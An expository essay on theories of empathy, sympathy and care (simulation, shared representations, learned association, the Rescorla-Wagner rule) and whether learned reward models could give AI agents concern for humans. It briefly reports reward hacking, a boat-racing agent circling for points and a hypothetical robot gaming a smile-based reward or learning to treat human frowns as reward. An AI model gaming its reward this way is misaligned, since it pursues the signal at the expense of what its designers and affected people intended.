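# Computational accounts of empathy and whether they could ground care for humans in artificial agents

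## What empathy, sympathy and care are, and what a computational account must explain

Empathy is a feeling that resembles another agent's feeling and is caused by it. For example, a person may wince at a stranger's fall or cheer up in cheerful company. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Empathy*, the psychologist Edward Titchener brought the word into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". David Hume and Adam Smith had already written about empathy in the eighteenth century, under the name of sympathy, and gave it a large part in their accounts of morality.

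A computational account of empathy describes the steps that produce it in enough detail that someone could in principle program them. In some accounts, an agent uses its own mental processes to simulate another's situation. In others, the agent uses the same internal states for itself and others, ordinary learning links signs of other people's feelings to one's own feelings, or the brain contains a reward that depends on how others fare. Psychologists and neuroscientists want to know which of these accounts is true of animals and people. AI safety researchers are also interested because empathic AI systems may be easier to make receptive to human values, as Millidge (2023) suggests in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*. Even a true account of empathy would not settle whether this is so, because feeling what someone feels is different from wanting them to be well.

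### One burn, several responses

Emotional contagion is the automatic form of empathy, and it requires no understanding of whose feeling it is. When a woman in a laboratory puts her palm on a hot plate and cries out, a man with his back to her may feel alarmed and his pulse may jump, even though he hasn't realized that anyone is hurt. He might attribute his reaction to something else, such as coffee. The usual example of contagion is newborn babies who cry when they hear another baby crying.

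The safety officer sees the blister, judges correctly that the pain is bad and will get worse, and feels nothing. He has cognitive empathy, which means knowing what another person feels, whether or not it moves you. This knowledge can serve any purpose, and Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, points out that chess players and negotiators take their opponents' point of view to beat them.

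A student looks at the palm and feels a sick lurch that she recognises as an echo of the woman's pain. This kind of empathy requires a clear sense of whose pain it is, so it cannot occur without a little cognitive empathy. The student can feel it without any wish for the woman's good. She may leave the room, since the lurch stops once the hand is out of sight. Psychologists use the terms "personal distress" and "empathic distress" for the state that drives her out. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, describes its usual result as a desire to disengage.

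Now suppose the woman faints. She feels nothing, but a friend beside her is still troubled. Batson uses a similar case, an unconscious accident victim, to argue that concern for someone does not require feeling as she feels. The friend has sympathy, which means being pleased by another's good and troubled by another's harm, without necessarily sharing the other's feeling. Sympathy also requires that the friend be troubled for the woman's sake. A supervisor who is upset because the burn will delay the experiment is not sympathising. Malbois (2023), in *What is Sympathy?*, describes the difference as one of focus: the object of both emotions is the accident, but it matters to the friend because of the woman and to the supervisor because of the schedule.

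The last person, a technician, was not there when the woman was burned. He hears about it that evening and spends an hour rearranging the rota so that she need not handle solvents until she heals. He is thinking about the timetable and feels nothing in particular, but he is acting from care, a lasting motive to promote another's welfare for its own sake. It would be odd if he never felt anything for her. Darwall (2002) says in *Welfare and Rational Care* that caring brings with it a set of emotions and habits of attention. But care differs from a pang of feeling because the motive persists when the feelings are absent.

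Darwall also uses the example of a deeply depressed person to show how empathy and sympathy can differ. Someone who empathises with her imagines how worthless she feels, while someone who sympathises with her sees that her welfare matters, which she cannot see herself. Sharing her feelings perfectly would lead the observer away from wanting her good. The example also shows that a person's good is not the same as what she wants, since she may prefer to stay in bed while knowing that she would be better off going out.

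### The same words in other hands

Few researchers use the words this way. In *These Things Called Empathy*, Batson distinguishes eight phenomena that go by the name, and his exchange with the primatologist Frans de Waal, printed under his 2009 essay, shows the confusion that results. Batson holds that "empathic concern" produces altruistic motives. De Waal answers with points about identification and mirror neurons. Batson replies that they are probably discussing different things, since he means feeling for someone and de Waal means feeling as that person does.

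Heyes, in *Empathy Is Not in Our Genes*, finds three main usages of "empathy": understanding another's feelings, any generous feeling towards others, and a feeling that both comes from and matches another's. She reports that most neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers now base their definitions on this match. This report uses her version, which counts emotional contagion as a form of empathy. Singer's definition excludes contagion because it requires the empathiser to know that the other person is the source of the feeling. Zaki (2016), in *Empathy*, uses a broader definition that includes both sharing and understanding feelings. Yalçın and DiPaola (2019), in *Modeling Empathy*, give the broadest definition: they define computational empathy as a system's ability to understand and respond to human thoughts, feelings and emotions, which would include a program that detects a frown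 and prints a kind sentence.

The disagreement also affects the data. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index is among the most influential questionnaires in the field, but *The anatomy of empathy* (Lockwood, 2016) observes that it has no specific measure of sharing another's feeling. It measures sympathy instead. A study that reports high "empathy" on that scale may therefore not have found empathy in the sense used here.

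| Term | Meaning from here on | Other usages |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | A feeling in one agent that another's feeling causes and that resembles it | "Affective empathy" in Lockwood; "sympathy" in Hume |
| Emotional contagion | The automatic form of empathy, which needs no understanding of whose feeling it is | A precursor of empathy for Singer, not a form of it |
| Cognitive empathy | Knowing what another feels, whether or not it moves one | "Theory of mind" or "mentalizing" in Singer |
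| Sympathy | Being pleased by another's good and troubled by another's harm, without necessarily sharing the feeling | "Empathic concern" in Batson, who confines it to people in need; "compassion" in Singer |
| Care | A lasting motive to promote another's welfare for its own sake | Close to "altruistic motivation" in Batson; Darwall adds that it must be for the person's sake too |

Darwall also requires that care involve concern for the person cared for. He imagines someone who comes to want another's welfare by mere association, as a miser comes to want money after years of wanting what it buys. This person wants the other's welfare as an end but may have no concern for the other person, so Darwall denies that this is care. Several of the mechanisms proposed for artificial agents work by association, so he might deny that they produce care even if they made an agent want human welfare as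 an end. The definition in the table is less strict, and a mechanism that fails it also fails Darwall's.

A machine's "feeling" here means only an internal state that its learning treats as good or bad, whether or not the machine experiences anything.

### What a reinforcement learning agent is

Most computational accounts borrow their terms from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Christian (2025) describes the standard parts in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*. An agent acts in an environment, which is in some state at any moment. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and is usually random at first. The reward function takes a state and an action and returns a number. The agent adjusts its policy to increase the total reward it can expect. Later rewards commonly count for less, so the total is r₀ + γr₁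 + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a fraction between 0 and 1.

A robot arm on the bench beside the woman might have a reward function that returns −10 whenever the sensor in its gripper gets too hot, and 0 otherwise. Nothing in that function refers to her hand. This matters because agents learn to get what the function specifies, even when the designer intended something else. Christian describes a boat-racing game for which Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, used the in-game points as the reward. The agent left the track and drove in circles around a harbour where items worth points kept reappearing. A robot rewarded for seeing smiling faces might also find a way to get its reward that its designer didn't intend.

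Two further parts are learned. A world model predicts what will happen, such as that swinging left will bring the gripper onto the hot plate. A learned reward model predicts how much reward a situation will bring, so the robot can avoid the plate before touching it. (Specialists often distinguish predicting immediate reward from predicting all future reward, which they call value.) Engineers also use learned reward models when nobody can write down the reward function. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of clips and asking which looked closer to a backflip. The training needed only a few hundred answers, given over about an hour. Companies train chatbots with reward models built from the same kind of comparison.

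In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) applies this scheme to the brain, which he says also has a reward function. Under that function, pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and dozens of other things are good or bad. Reward, on his view, is a signal inside the head, so a piece of cheese is not itself a reward. He describes a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward arrived and now seems good as an end in itself.

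The remaining term is internal representation, the list of numbers into which a neural network turns its input. A list of two numbers fixes a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of a thousand fixes a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, where distance works in the same way. Situations that the network handles alike tend to lie close together. As a greatly simplified example, suppose the robot uses only two numbers. It represents a burn to its own gripper as (1, 0), a burn to the woman's hand as (1, 0.2) and a quiet bench as (0, 0). The two burns are 0.2 apart, while the bench is at least 1 away from either. Suppose also that the learned reward model is −10 times the first number plus *w* times the second, with *w* starting at zero. If the robot has only ever experienced burns to itself, *w* is still zero, and the model predicts −10 for the woman's burn as well, even though nobody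 programmed it to do so.

### The failures to explain

An empathic failure is the absence, weakening or reversal of empathy or sympathy where it would be warranted. People in the helping professions can develop compassion fatigue, in which they stop responding to the suffering they meet every day. People also avoid occasions for empathy, or notice one and decide not to empathize, and *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* allows for this in its account of the empathic process. Concern does not grow in proportion to the number of people who need it, and people favour members of their own group over strangers with an equal or better claim to concern. They may also take pleasure in an enemy's pain.

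Heyes reports the complaint of critics such as the psychologist Paul Bloom that empathy makes people "innumerate and biased". These patterns are evidence about how empathy works. People often do not match the feelings they perceive, so an account on which they always do is false. Pleasure at an enemy's pain is especially informative because the observer must register the pain to enjoy it, which shows that someone can perceive another's pain accurately and still have a motive opposed to care. The patterns also matter to engineers, since a mechanism copied from humans could bring its failures with it.

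### Three tests for any mechanism

A computational account of empathy must explain whether its mechanism produces a motive to help or only a representation of the other person's state, since someone can know that another person is in pain and do nothing about it. Singer reports that in psychopathy the understanding of other minds is intact while the tendency to empathise is reduced. Engineers can build a the same gap into a program. In inverse reinforcement learning, a technique Christian describes, a program observes a person's actions and infers what reward function she seems to pursue. The program helps her only if it then adopts that function as its own and pursues it on her behalf. A robot that sees her reach for a coffee cup should get the coffee for her, not for itself. Christian adds that adopting a person's goals still falls short of care, which often means giving help that nobody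 asked for, and with children means refusing what they ask.

Having a motive is not enough either, since the student who left the room had one. Eric Stocks, a psychologist who commented on Batson's essay, reported from his own research that imagining oneself in a victim's place tends to reproduce the victim's feeling, and that an unpleasant feeling produced this way is associated with helping only when there is no easier way to get rid of it. *(State) empathy* similarly reports the proposal that empathy leads to helping through compassion rather than directly. So the motive has to be one that only an improvement in the other's condition will satisfy.

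The robot's motive does not survive further learning. When the woman burns her hand and the gripper stays cool, the reward function returns 0 where the model predicted −10, and the error pushes *w* up. If the robot keeps encountering both her burns and its own, *w* settles at 50, where the model predicts 0 for hers and still −10 for its own. Moving the two points closer together slows this change but does not prevent it. The robot would have to treat both burns alike only if the points coincided, and then it could not tell whose hand to cool. Byrnes states a general rule for brains, that learning soon removes any desire that does not track a real pattern in the reward function. *Against empathy-by-default* argues that people easily attach different feelings to things that are partly alike, such as tofu and feta.

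The rule applies less strongly to a system that stops learning before its release, and Byrnes notes this contrast with the brain. Such a system could keep an accidental concern if the concern was still present when training ended and nobody trained the system again. A reward function that responded to the woman's condition would be a more reliable basis, because further learning would then reinforce the concern.

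A computational account of empathy must also explain whether the mechanism it describes would take humans as its object. Byrnes's theory, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, relies on a brain signal that marks the thought of a conspecific, a member of the same species. The cues behind such a signal are fallible even in people, who have been indifferent to the suffering of slaves and tender towards teddy bears. In an artificial agent, a similar signal might not pick out humans at all, since the nearest thing to a conspecific for a robot arm is another robot arm.

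Human sympathy does not seem to depend on likeness to oneself, which is somewhat encouraging for artificial agents that are unlike us. Batson and his colleagues had undergraduate women read about a volunteer helping "Kayla" recover from a badly broken leg, where Kayla was a student, a small child, a dog or a puppy. The readers rated the student as most similar to themselves but reported less concern for her (4.25 on a scale from 1 to 7) than for the child (5.42), the dog (5.22) or the puppy (4.84). This is one experiment on what people say they feel about a story, and the difference may be due only to children and dogs being more helpless than students. Batson explains sympathy for strangers as an extension of parents' care for their young. If he is right, the result is less encouraging for machines, which have no such instinct to extend unless someone builds one in.

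## Simulation, shared representations and learned associations: three theories of feeling what others feel

The student who looks at the burned palm feels a lurch although nothing has touched her hand. Researchers have three main theories of where that feeling comes from. Simulation theorists think that the student treats the woman's situation as if it were her own and lets her own emotions respond to it. The psychologist Stephanie Preston and the primatologist Frans de Waal think that perceiving another's pain activates the same internal states as being in pain. Heyes thinks that the sight of a burned hand moves the student because similar sights have accompanied her own pain.

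One person could come to share others' feelings in all of these ways. Yalçın and DiPaola describe a scheme by the psychologist Martin Hoffman that lists five routes to an empathic feeling, including mimicry, conditioning and perspective-taking, and allows one person to use several. The theories still differ on when the feeling will fail to appear, and an engineer would have to build a different system to copy each one.

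### Simulation

Simulation means working out another's mental state by using one's own mental processes as if one were in the other's situation. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose book *Simulating Minds* appeared in 2006, is one of the theory's main defenders.

The input to the simulation is the woman's situation as the student understands it, with a bare palm touching a hot plate for a second. The student pretends to be in that situation, which sets off weaker versions of the processes that a real burn would set off. She keeps the result from guiding her movements, so she doesn't snatch her own hand away. The output is a feeling something like pain, which she attributes to the woman. A successful simulation therefore gives her cognitive empathy as well as the feeling.

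The traditional rival to this view is "theory-theory", the idea that people understand one another by applying general knowledge, much as they understand engines or the weather. The safety officer reasons this way. He knows that burns of this depth hurt for days, sees that the woman has one, and concludes that she will hurt for days. Unlike a simulator, who must have the machinery for feeling pain in order to run it, he could get the right answer without ever having felt pain.

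A simulator goes wrong where the other person differs from her, and she can do so in two ways. Let *x* be the woman's real situation and *x̂* the student's version of it. Let *f*_W be the woman's way of turning situations into feelings, and *f*_S the student's. The student's error is then

*f*_S(*x̂*) − *f*_W(*x*) = [*f*_S(*x̂*) − *f*_S(*x*)] + [*f*_S(*x*) − *f*_W(*x*)].

The first bracket is the error from misunderstanding the situation, and the second is the error from having different emotions. Suppose the woman's distress is 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, partly because she is due to play in a piano recital on Saturday. The student doesn't know about the recital and estimates her distress at 4. If she did know, she would estimate it at 7, because she is calmer than the woman. Her error of −5 consists of −3 for the missing recital and −2 for her calmer temperament. A friend can remove the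 −3 by mentioning the recital, but more facts about Saturday won't remove the −2. The student could correct for it if she knew that she was unusually calm, but she would then be using general knowledge about people, as the safety officer does.

The student also has to keep her own knowledge out of the input. If she knows that the plate had been cooling for ten minutes and the woman does not, she will underestimate the woman's fright unless she sets that knowledge aside. On this theory, mistakes about others should lean towards the observer's own beliefs and temperament, and be worst for people whose circumstances the observer knows least about.

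For a machine, the second bracket is the larger worry. The robot arm on the bench could roughly simulate a burn by passing "gripper on hot plate" to its learned reward model, which would return −10. For a missed recital, it has no comparable situation to pass to the model. However well it understood the woman's plans, its simulation would return 0 for that part of her distress, because no situation of its own has ever been bad in that way.

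Simulation can also occur without deliberate imagination. Yalçın and DiPaola report that Goldman distinguishes low-level from high-level empathy, and that his later work describes a "mirroring" route and a "reconstructive" one. The student's pretending belongs to the high level. At the low level, the observer reacts automatically to a face or a movement. The usual evidence for such a route is mirror neurons, cells in a monkey's brain that fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else grasp something. In 1998 Goldman and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese suggested that these cells support the simulation of other minds. This suggestion needs some caution, because the cells that prompted it respond to hand movements, and recognising a grasp is very different from feeling a pain. At this low level, simulation theory closely resembles the theory of Preston and de Waal.

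### Shared representations

*Empathy: Its ultimate and proximate bases* (Preston and de Waal, 2002) proposes the perception-action model. In this model, perceiving another's state activates the observer's own representations of that state, which trigger bodily responses without the observer having to pretend anything.

In the case of the burned hand, the student must first attend to the woman. If the student is absorbed in her phone, little will happen. Seeing the palm and the grimace activates the student's own representation of burning pain, along with whatever she has stored about similar accidents and this particular woman. A representation here is a pattern of activity across many neurons that reliably occurs in response to a given stimulus and that experience can alter. The representation of burning pain is already connected to the student's heart, sweat glands and face because it was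 active whenever she burned herself. Her pulse rises and she begins to wince, unless something inhibits the response. Her bodily state then suits the woman's situation better than it suits her own.

These steps don't record whose pain it is. The robot arm's first number was the same for both burns, so it is a shared representation in the strict sense. A robot that had only that number might respond to the woman's burn by cooling its own gripper, which is the same mistake the man makes when he blames his racing pulse on coffee.

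A separate process therefore has to keep track of whose feeling it is. The philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont and Singer included this requirement in their 2006 definition of empathy. They also proposed that the observer's appraisal of the situation adjusts the response. Yalçın and DiPaola, who summarise the model, divide this appraisal into an early part, which deals directly with the emotional signal, and a late part, in which other considerations modify and slow the response. These include the intensity of the emotion, how close the two people are, their surroundings and the observer's mood. For example, a student who learns that the woman was showing off with the hot plate may feel less for her.

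In Preston and de Waal's model, children gradually develop the ability to tell their own feelings from other people's. A baby has little of this ability and cries when other babies cry. As a child gains experience of causing her own movements, some of her brain circuits come to respond mainly to actions she produces, and activity in these circuits can mark an action as hers. The front of her brain also matures and suppresses more of the automatic response. The model therefore treats contagion and an adult's informed sympathy as different in degree, whereas de Vignemont and Singer treat them as separate kinds of response.

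Preston and de Waal explain why empathy is stronger towards some targets than others by how representations change with experience. Someone who has known the woman for years has a richer representation of her, with many remembered episodes. This friend will notice her distress from further away and from slighter signs than a stranger would, and will feel more of it. Similarity also strengthens empathy, for a related reason. A monkey stretching out its arm activates a person's own pattern for reaching more than a mouse does, and a mouse more than a lizard, because the monkey's limbs and movements are the most like ours and the lizard's are the least. Long familiarity can make up for a lack of similarity, as it does between people and their pets. An observer who has been burned herself should also respond more than one who has not.

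If people always use their own representations to grasp another's state, then every case of empathy involves some projection. Its accuracy depends on how well the observer's representations fit the other person. The simulator has a similar problem, but needs to know more about the woman's circumstances to correct it, while on the perception-action model the student gets better mainly by spending time with her.

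Sharing another person's state can also make people treat each other worse. When someone's bad mood puts an observer in a bad mood, she may misread her own feeling as a sign that he is angry with her and respond angrily. A baby's crying can distress a parent to the point of mistreating the baby. In such cases the observer has matched the other person's state but failed to understand where her feeling came from or to control it.

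Preston and de Waal think that nervous systems came to use the same codes for perceiving and acting because this was an efficient way to respond to the world, and that animals later put these shared codes to social use as they lived in groups and raised young. Helping is not the purpose of the mechanism in this model. An animal can also use it against competitors, since a good sense of what hurts a rival is useful for hurting him. Yalçın and DiPaola describe the "Russian doll" version of the theory, in which contagion is the innermost layer. The next layer, which gives rise to concern and consolation, requires an ability to regulate one's own emotions. The outermost consists of perspective-taking and other reasoning about minds. Each layer depends on those inside it. An engineer who built only the innermost layer would get a machine that became upset when people did, much like the student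 who left the room.

### Learned associations

In the perception-action model, the observer's pattern for pain responds to the sight of another's pain. Heyes asks how it came to respond this way, since a grimace does not look like anything the observer feels. Her nervous system has to connect the sight with the feeling.

To answer this, she first divides empathy into two systems, Empathy1 and Empathy2. Empathy1 is automatic and fast, takes little mental effort, and hardly depends on the person's intentions. It can start from a facial expression, a gesture, a sound, a situation such as a needle going into skin, or a description vivid enough to make someone imagine one of these. When the man with his back to the hot plate hears the cry, Empathy1 makes his pulse jump.

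Empathy2 is a controlled process. It appraises the man's jolt together with other information, such as whether the cry was real or came from a film, what the woman is to him and what he was doing. He may also think about the feeling itself and realize that he is upset because she is in pain. The appraisal can strengthen or dampen the jolt. It can also produce an action, which Heyes says may be hostile as well as kind. Empathy2 could in principle generate a matching feeling without Empathy1. Heyes doubts that this happens often, because researchers who record people's facial muscles, heart rate and sweating find automatic matching almost everywhere they look for it.

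Heyes's Learned Matching hypothesis is that Empathy1 comes from ordinary associative learning, the kind by which a dog learns to salivate at a bell. The learner comes to associate the outward signs of an emotion with the feeling of the same emotion. For this to happen, the learner must experience the two together, and Heyes identifies three sources of such experience.

A baby who cries feels distress and hears crying at the same moment, so she can learn to associate the two without anyone else. The same goes for any expression that people can perceive in themselves, such as a clenched fist. But people can't see their own wince the way they see someone else's. Heyes calls such expressions "perceptually opaque", and people can learn to associate them with feelings only through others.

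Some of these associations come from people feeling the same thing at the same time. A supporter in a football crowd sees faces fall when she is disappointed and fists go up when she is elated. If the fire alarm goes off in the laboratory, the student sees wide eyes around her while she is frightened too.

The remaining source is imitation by caregivers. A parent who pulls a sad face at a sad baby shows the baby what its feeling looks like from the outside. Heyes cites figures to show that this happens often. Western infants spend about 65 per cent of their waking hours face to face with a caregiver. The two match each other's behaviour about once a minute, and in 79 per cent of the matches the caregiver has copied the baby. Mothers mirror anger and sadness as well as happiness and surprise.

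The student has therefore spent years learning the associations that make her respond to the burned hand. She has heard herself cry out in pain, seen blisters on her own skin while they hurt, and watched her parents wince along with her when she fell over. The woman's cry, palm and face now trigger the feeling she learned to associate with them.

Heyes accepts that genes contribute to differences in empathy, but twin studies use measures that do not separate matching another person's feelings from understanding them. People may therefore inherit an interest in others, or an ability to recognise or control emotions, rather than a mechanism for matching feelings.

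The hypothesis also describes the conditions that produce emotional contagion, and none of them is specific to one species. An animal must express emotion, be able to detect others' expressions, encounter those expressions while feeling the same emotion itself, and be able to learn associations. Newen (2026), in *Animal empathy reconsidered*, reports that researchers still disagree about which animals share empathy with us. If Heyes is right, contagion at least should be very common, because animals that live together face the same dangers, and even invertebrates can learn associations. It should also cross species, since dogs and their owners, for example, are startled by the same loud noises and pleased to see the same visitors.

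### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Heyes does not commit herself to an equation. She says that the learning depends on contiguity, meaning that the two events occur close together in time, and on contingency, meaning that one predicts the other. The best-known formula for learning of this kind is the one that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972:

Δ*V* = *αβ*(*λ* − Σ*V*)

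*V* is the strength of the link between a cue and an outcome, and Δ*V* is the change in it after one experience. The learning rate *αβ* depends on how noticeable the cue is and on the outcome. *λ* is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and Σ*V* is the total strength of all the cues present, or in effect what the learner expected. The link changes in proportion to the learner's surprise, so it stops changing when the outcome is what she expected. The correction that increased the robot arm's *w* has the same form.

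Here the cue is the sight of another person in pain, and the outcome is the observer's own feeling. As a simplification, feelings lie on a single scale, with 1 for distress, 0 for no particular feeling and −1 for pleasure, and the learning rate is 0.2. Suppose a child who has not yet linked the two sees someone in pain while she is in distress herself. *V* starts at 0, and the first experience raises it by 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.20. The second raises it by 0.2 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.16, to 0.36. After ten such experiences *V* is 0.89, and the sight of pain by itself produces most of the distress. How *V* changes after that depends on what she feels in later encounters.

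| What the observer feels when she sees another in pain | *V* at the start | After 1 experience | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress (*λ* = 1) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Afterwards, nothing in particular (*λ* = 0) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Or afterwards, pleasure (*λ* = −1) | 0.89 | 0.51 | −0.03 | −0.80 |

After three pleasant experiences the link passes zero, and after ten the sight of pain is enjoyable. The learning rate, which is invented for this example, affects the speed of the change but not its direction. Such pairings also occur in ordinary life, as when a card player hears her opponent groan each time she wins a hand. The reversal has some experimental support. Heyes cites a 1982 study by Basil Englis and colleagues in which, after sixteen contrary pairings, adults either became indifferent to another person's emotions or responded with something like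 envy or sadism.

The rule also explains why coincidence alone does not always produce learning. Suppose a man hates his job so much that the laboratory already produces distress at full strength, with *V* = 1. A colleague cries out in pain beside him. He hears the cry while distressed, but Σ*V* is already 1, so the change is 0.2 × (1 − 1) = 0 and the cry gains no strength. He would have felt just as bad without it. In practice, contingency means that a cue must help predict the learner's own feelings beyond what other cues already predict.

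Because the formula adds up the strengths of separate cues, it can also describe a response to someone new. If ten features of a pained face and voice each contribute an equal share of the 0.89, a stranger who shows only four of them will produce a response of 0.36. She might show fewer because she comes from a place where people express pain differently.

The formula covers only the path from outward sign to feeling, but Heyes thinks the links also run the other way, so that a feeling can call up its outward sign.

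### Where the theories compete and where they fit together

Heyes presents Learned Matching as an alternative to the view that people are born with a mechanism for matching feelings, and she names Preston and de Waal as that view's most prominent defenders. She objects that such theories locate the mechanism in the genes and in certain parts of the brain without explaining how it works. This criticism is only partly fair, because Preston and de Waal gave experience a large role from the start and regarded conditioning as compatible with their model, provided that the things an animal associates can be rich and changeable.

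The remaining, narrower disagreement is about whether people learn matching associations more easily than others. Evolution could have made it easier to learn that a scream goes with fear than that it goes with joy. Heyes allows for this possibility but says she has found no evidence of it. An inherited mechanism should withstand ordinary experience, including seeing a great deal of pain, as our ancestors surely did, whereas under Learned Matching, contrary experience should erode or reverse the response.

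Defenders of the perception-action model object that mammals help distressed companions without any training or reward, so association cannot be the whole explanation. This objection is weaker than it seems, because animals hear their own cries and take fright along with their cage mates without being trained, and these are the experiences that Learned Matching requires. Heyes's hypothesis also explains only why one animal catches another's feeling, not why it helps. In that account, what the animal does about the feeling depends on Empathy2.

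Simulation conflicts with both of the other theories on what the observer responds to. Suppose the woman with the burned hand smiles bravely and says she is fine. A student who simulates her situation starts from the hot plate and so feels pain. A student who relied only on associations with faces would feel some of the cheerfulness in the smile. Learned Matching can explain the first student's pain only because situations and signs of injury can also be cues, and only to the extent that they resemble ones she has met before. Simulation handles novel cases better. A reader can feel for an astronaut whose tether has snapped, even if the reader has never been in space or seen anyone's face in that predicament. But a simulation draws on feelings the observer already has, and she may have learned some of what triggers them.

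The theories fit together best as answers to different questions. The perception-action model describes what happens in an observer who already has shared representations, and Learned Matching describes how the observer might have acquired them. Heyes suggests that a brain area such as the anterior insula, which is active when people feel disgust, would start out serving only the person's own feelings. Experience would then connect it to the areas that perceive other people's expressions, so that it responded to both. She notes that nobody had tested this for the areas concerned with bodily feeling, though there is considerable evidence that areas concerned with movement acquire their mirror properties in this way. Deliberate simulation could then be one of the Empathy2 processes that act on these learned responses.

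All three theories explain empathy by the observer's reuse of her own feelings, so even together they may be incomplete. Lockwood concludes from her review of brain studies that responses to other people's pain and reward can rely both on brain activity that also occurs during the observer's own experiences and on activity that does not. If some of this activity is specific to other people's experiences, a machine that only reuses its representations of itself may lack part of what makes humans respond to one another.

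### What each theory predicts about failure

The theories differ most clearly in how they explain fatigue. According to Preston and de Waal's theory, a nurse who has seen a thousand burns has a very rich representation of burns and ought to respond more strongly than a beginner. If she responds less, she must be inhibiting the response or directing her attention elsewhere, and they suggest that observers turn their attention away when helping would demand too much of them. According to Learned Matching, her response itself has changed because she saw those burns while feeling calm and busy, as in the second row of figures above. For this reason, Heyes counts the decline of empathy during medical training as support for her hypothesis. But calm exposure explains only numbness. A nurse who is miserable every time a patient is miserable experiences the pairings in the first row, and her distress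 should persist until it exhausts her. People call both conditions "compassion fatigue", but the same remedy is unlikely to suit both.

The perception-action model and Learned Matching both predict more empathy towards familiar people, so a familiar rival is a better test between them. Two brothers who spent their childhood competing know each other extremely well. On the perception-action model, each has a rich representation of the other and should register his distress keenly, whatever he then wants to do about it. Learned Matching instead predicts that years of one brother crying when the other won should have weakened or reversed the matching response.

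Any of the theories can easily explain group bias when the groups differ in looks, language or way of life. The bias is harder to explain when an experimenter has just created the groups by an arbitrary rule, because members of the other group then have the same kinds of faces and voices as one's own, and there has been no time to learn contrary pairings. Heyes, like Preston and de Waal, can appeal to attention, since an observer who knows that someone belongs to the other group may look less closely at signs of distress. Heyes can also appeal to appraisal by Empathy2. In these explanations the bias comes from something other than the matching mechanism, so an engineer who copied only that mechanism would not necessarily copy the bias.

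Simulation and shared representation both depend on the agent's likeness to a person, and an artificial agent may have very little. Learned Matching requires only that the agent's good and bad states occur together with signs of the same kind of state in people, and roboticists have used imitation by a human caregiver to give robots simple matching responses. But whether the agent learns to match people's states or respond in the opposite way depends on how its interests line up with theirs. If the robot arm earns reward for speed, and the people around it frown when it moves fast, it will have a good state whenever they have a bad one. By the Rescorla-Wagner rule, it will then learn to treat a frown as a sign of reward.

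In the table below, the entries for simulation and the perception-action model's entry on fatigue are inferences from how each mechanism works. Many of the other predictions come from Preston and de Waal or from Heyes.

| | Simulation | Perception-action model | Learned Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | A tired or busy observer simulates less often, but the feeling is as strong as before when she does | Repeated exposure should strengthen the response; any decline comes from inhibition or diverted attention | Calm exposure weakens the response itself, and exposure while distressed maintains it; new pairings can restore it |
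| Familiarity | More accurate, because the observer knows more about the other's situation; not necessarily stronger | Stronger and more accurate, because the representation of the other is richer | Stronger where the two have shared feelings; weaker or reversed where one's gain was the other's loss |
| Group bias | Comes from ignorance of the others' circumstances or from not trying to imagine them; information should reduce it | Comes from unlikeness, lack of mutual dependence and lack of attention | Comes from unfamiliar expressions, inattention or a history of rivalry; shared experience should reduce it |
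| Unfamiliar kinds of target | The observer projects her own reactions and may be wrong without noticing; no response where she has no corresponding feeling | Weakens as the target's body and movements become less like the observer's; long acquaintance can compensate | Weak at first, except where the target's signs resemble ones already learned; shared experience can then build a link to almost any kind of target |

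## Whether concern for others arises by default in an agent that learns its reward

Under Learned Matching, an agent comes to respond to other people's feelings only if its own good and bad states have coincided with theirs. Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that concern for others could begin without this history. He thinks an agent that learns to predict its own rewards will also place some value on what happens to others, because it represents their experiences in much the same way as its own. Spillover here means the value an agent gives to another's experience only because it resembles the agent's own. If Millidge is right, engineers might get the beginnings of concern for humans without designing it. Steven Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that experience would remove the spillover almost immediately.

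### Millidge's argument

Millidge starts by contrasting the cortex's world model, which describes each situation with a great many numbers, with the reward signals from elsewhere in the brain, which amount to a handful of numbers or perhaps only one. The brain has to learn which descriptions go with reward, but it experiences only a tiny fraction of the possible situations. It also has to judge imagined situations when it plans. It therefore needs a learned reward model that generalises to situations it has not met.

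A good world model also reuses its concepts. Being hurt has similar causes and effects whoever is hurt, so a single concept can cover everyone. Millidge estimates that a model with entirely separate concepts for "I am hurt" and "she is hurt" would need at least twice as much storage and data. He concludes that the agent will probably represent the two situations similarly. A reward model that generalises smoothly will then predict something bad when she is hurt, as the robot arm's reward model did when the woman was burned.

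Millidge thinks the basic empathic response came with the design of the mammalian brain, and that evolution then adjusted it, often by weakening it towards rivals and outsiders. A more common account is that empathy is a special ability that evolved because animals that helped each other did better. AIXI, a theoretical agent that can look up the true reward of any situation it imagines, would understand people extremely well but feel nothing for them. Millidge's argument doesn't cover agents of this kind, because they have no learned reward to generalise.

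If this account is right, empathy should be stronger towards those more similar to oneself, and Millidge points out that people empathise more with more closely related species. Psychopathy should come with wider problems in learning from reward and punishment, which he says it does. Artificial networks that learn among other agents should develop units like mirror neurons. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), based on a master's project at the University of Bath, reports shared representations of this sort in artificial networks with suitable capacity and some coupling between self and other.

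Most of these findings would also fit the perception-action model, which Millidge describes as very similar to his own theory. They don't test his theory's distinctive claim that the response needs no special mechanism.

### Tofu and feta

A partial resemblance between two things does not tie the value of one to the value of the other. Tofu and feta, for example, look alike, and people pick up both with a fork, but Byrnes observes that adults easily hold separate opinions about them. A child who loves tofu and has never come across feta may feel well disposed towards the first piece she sees, but only until she tastes it or someone tells her what it is.

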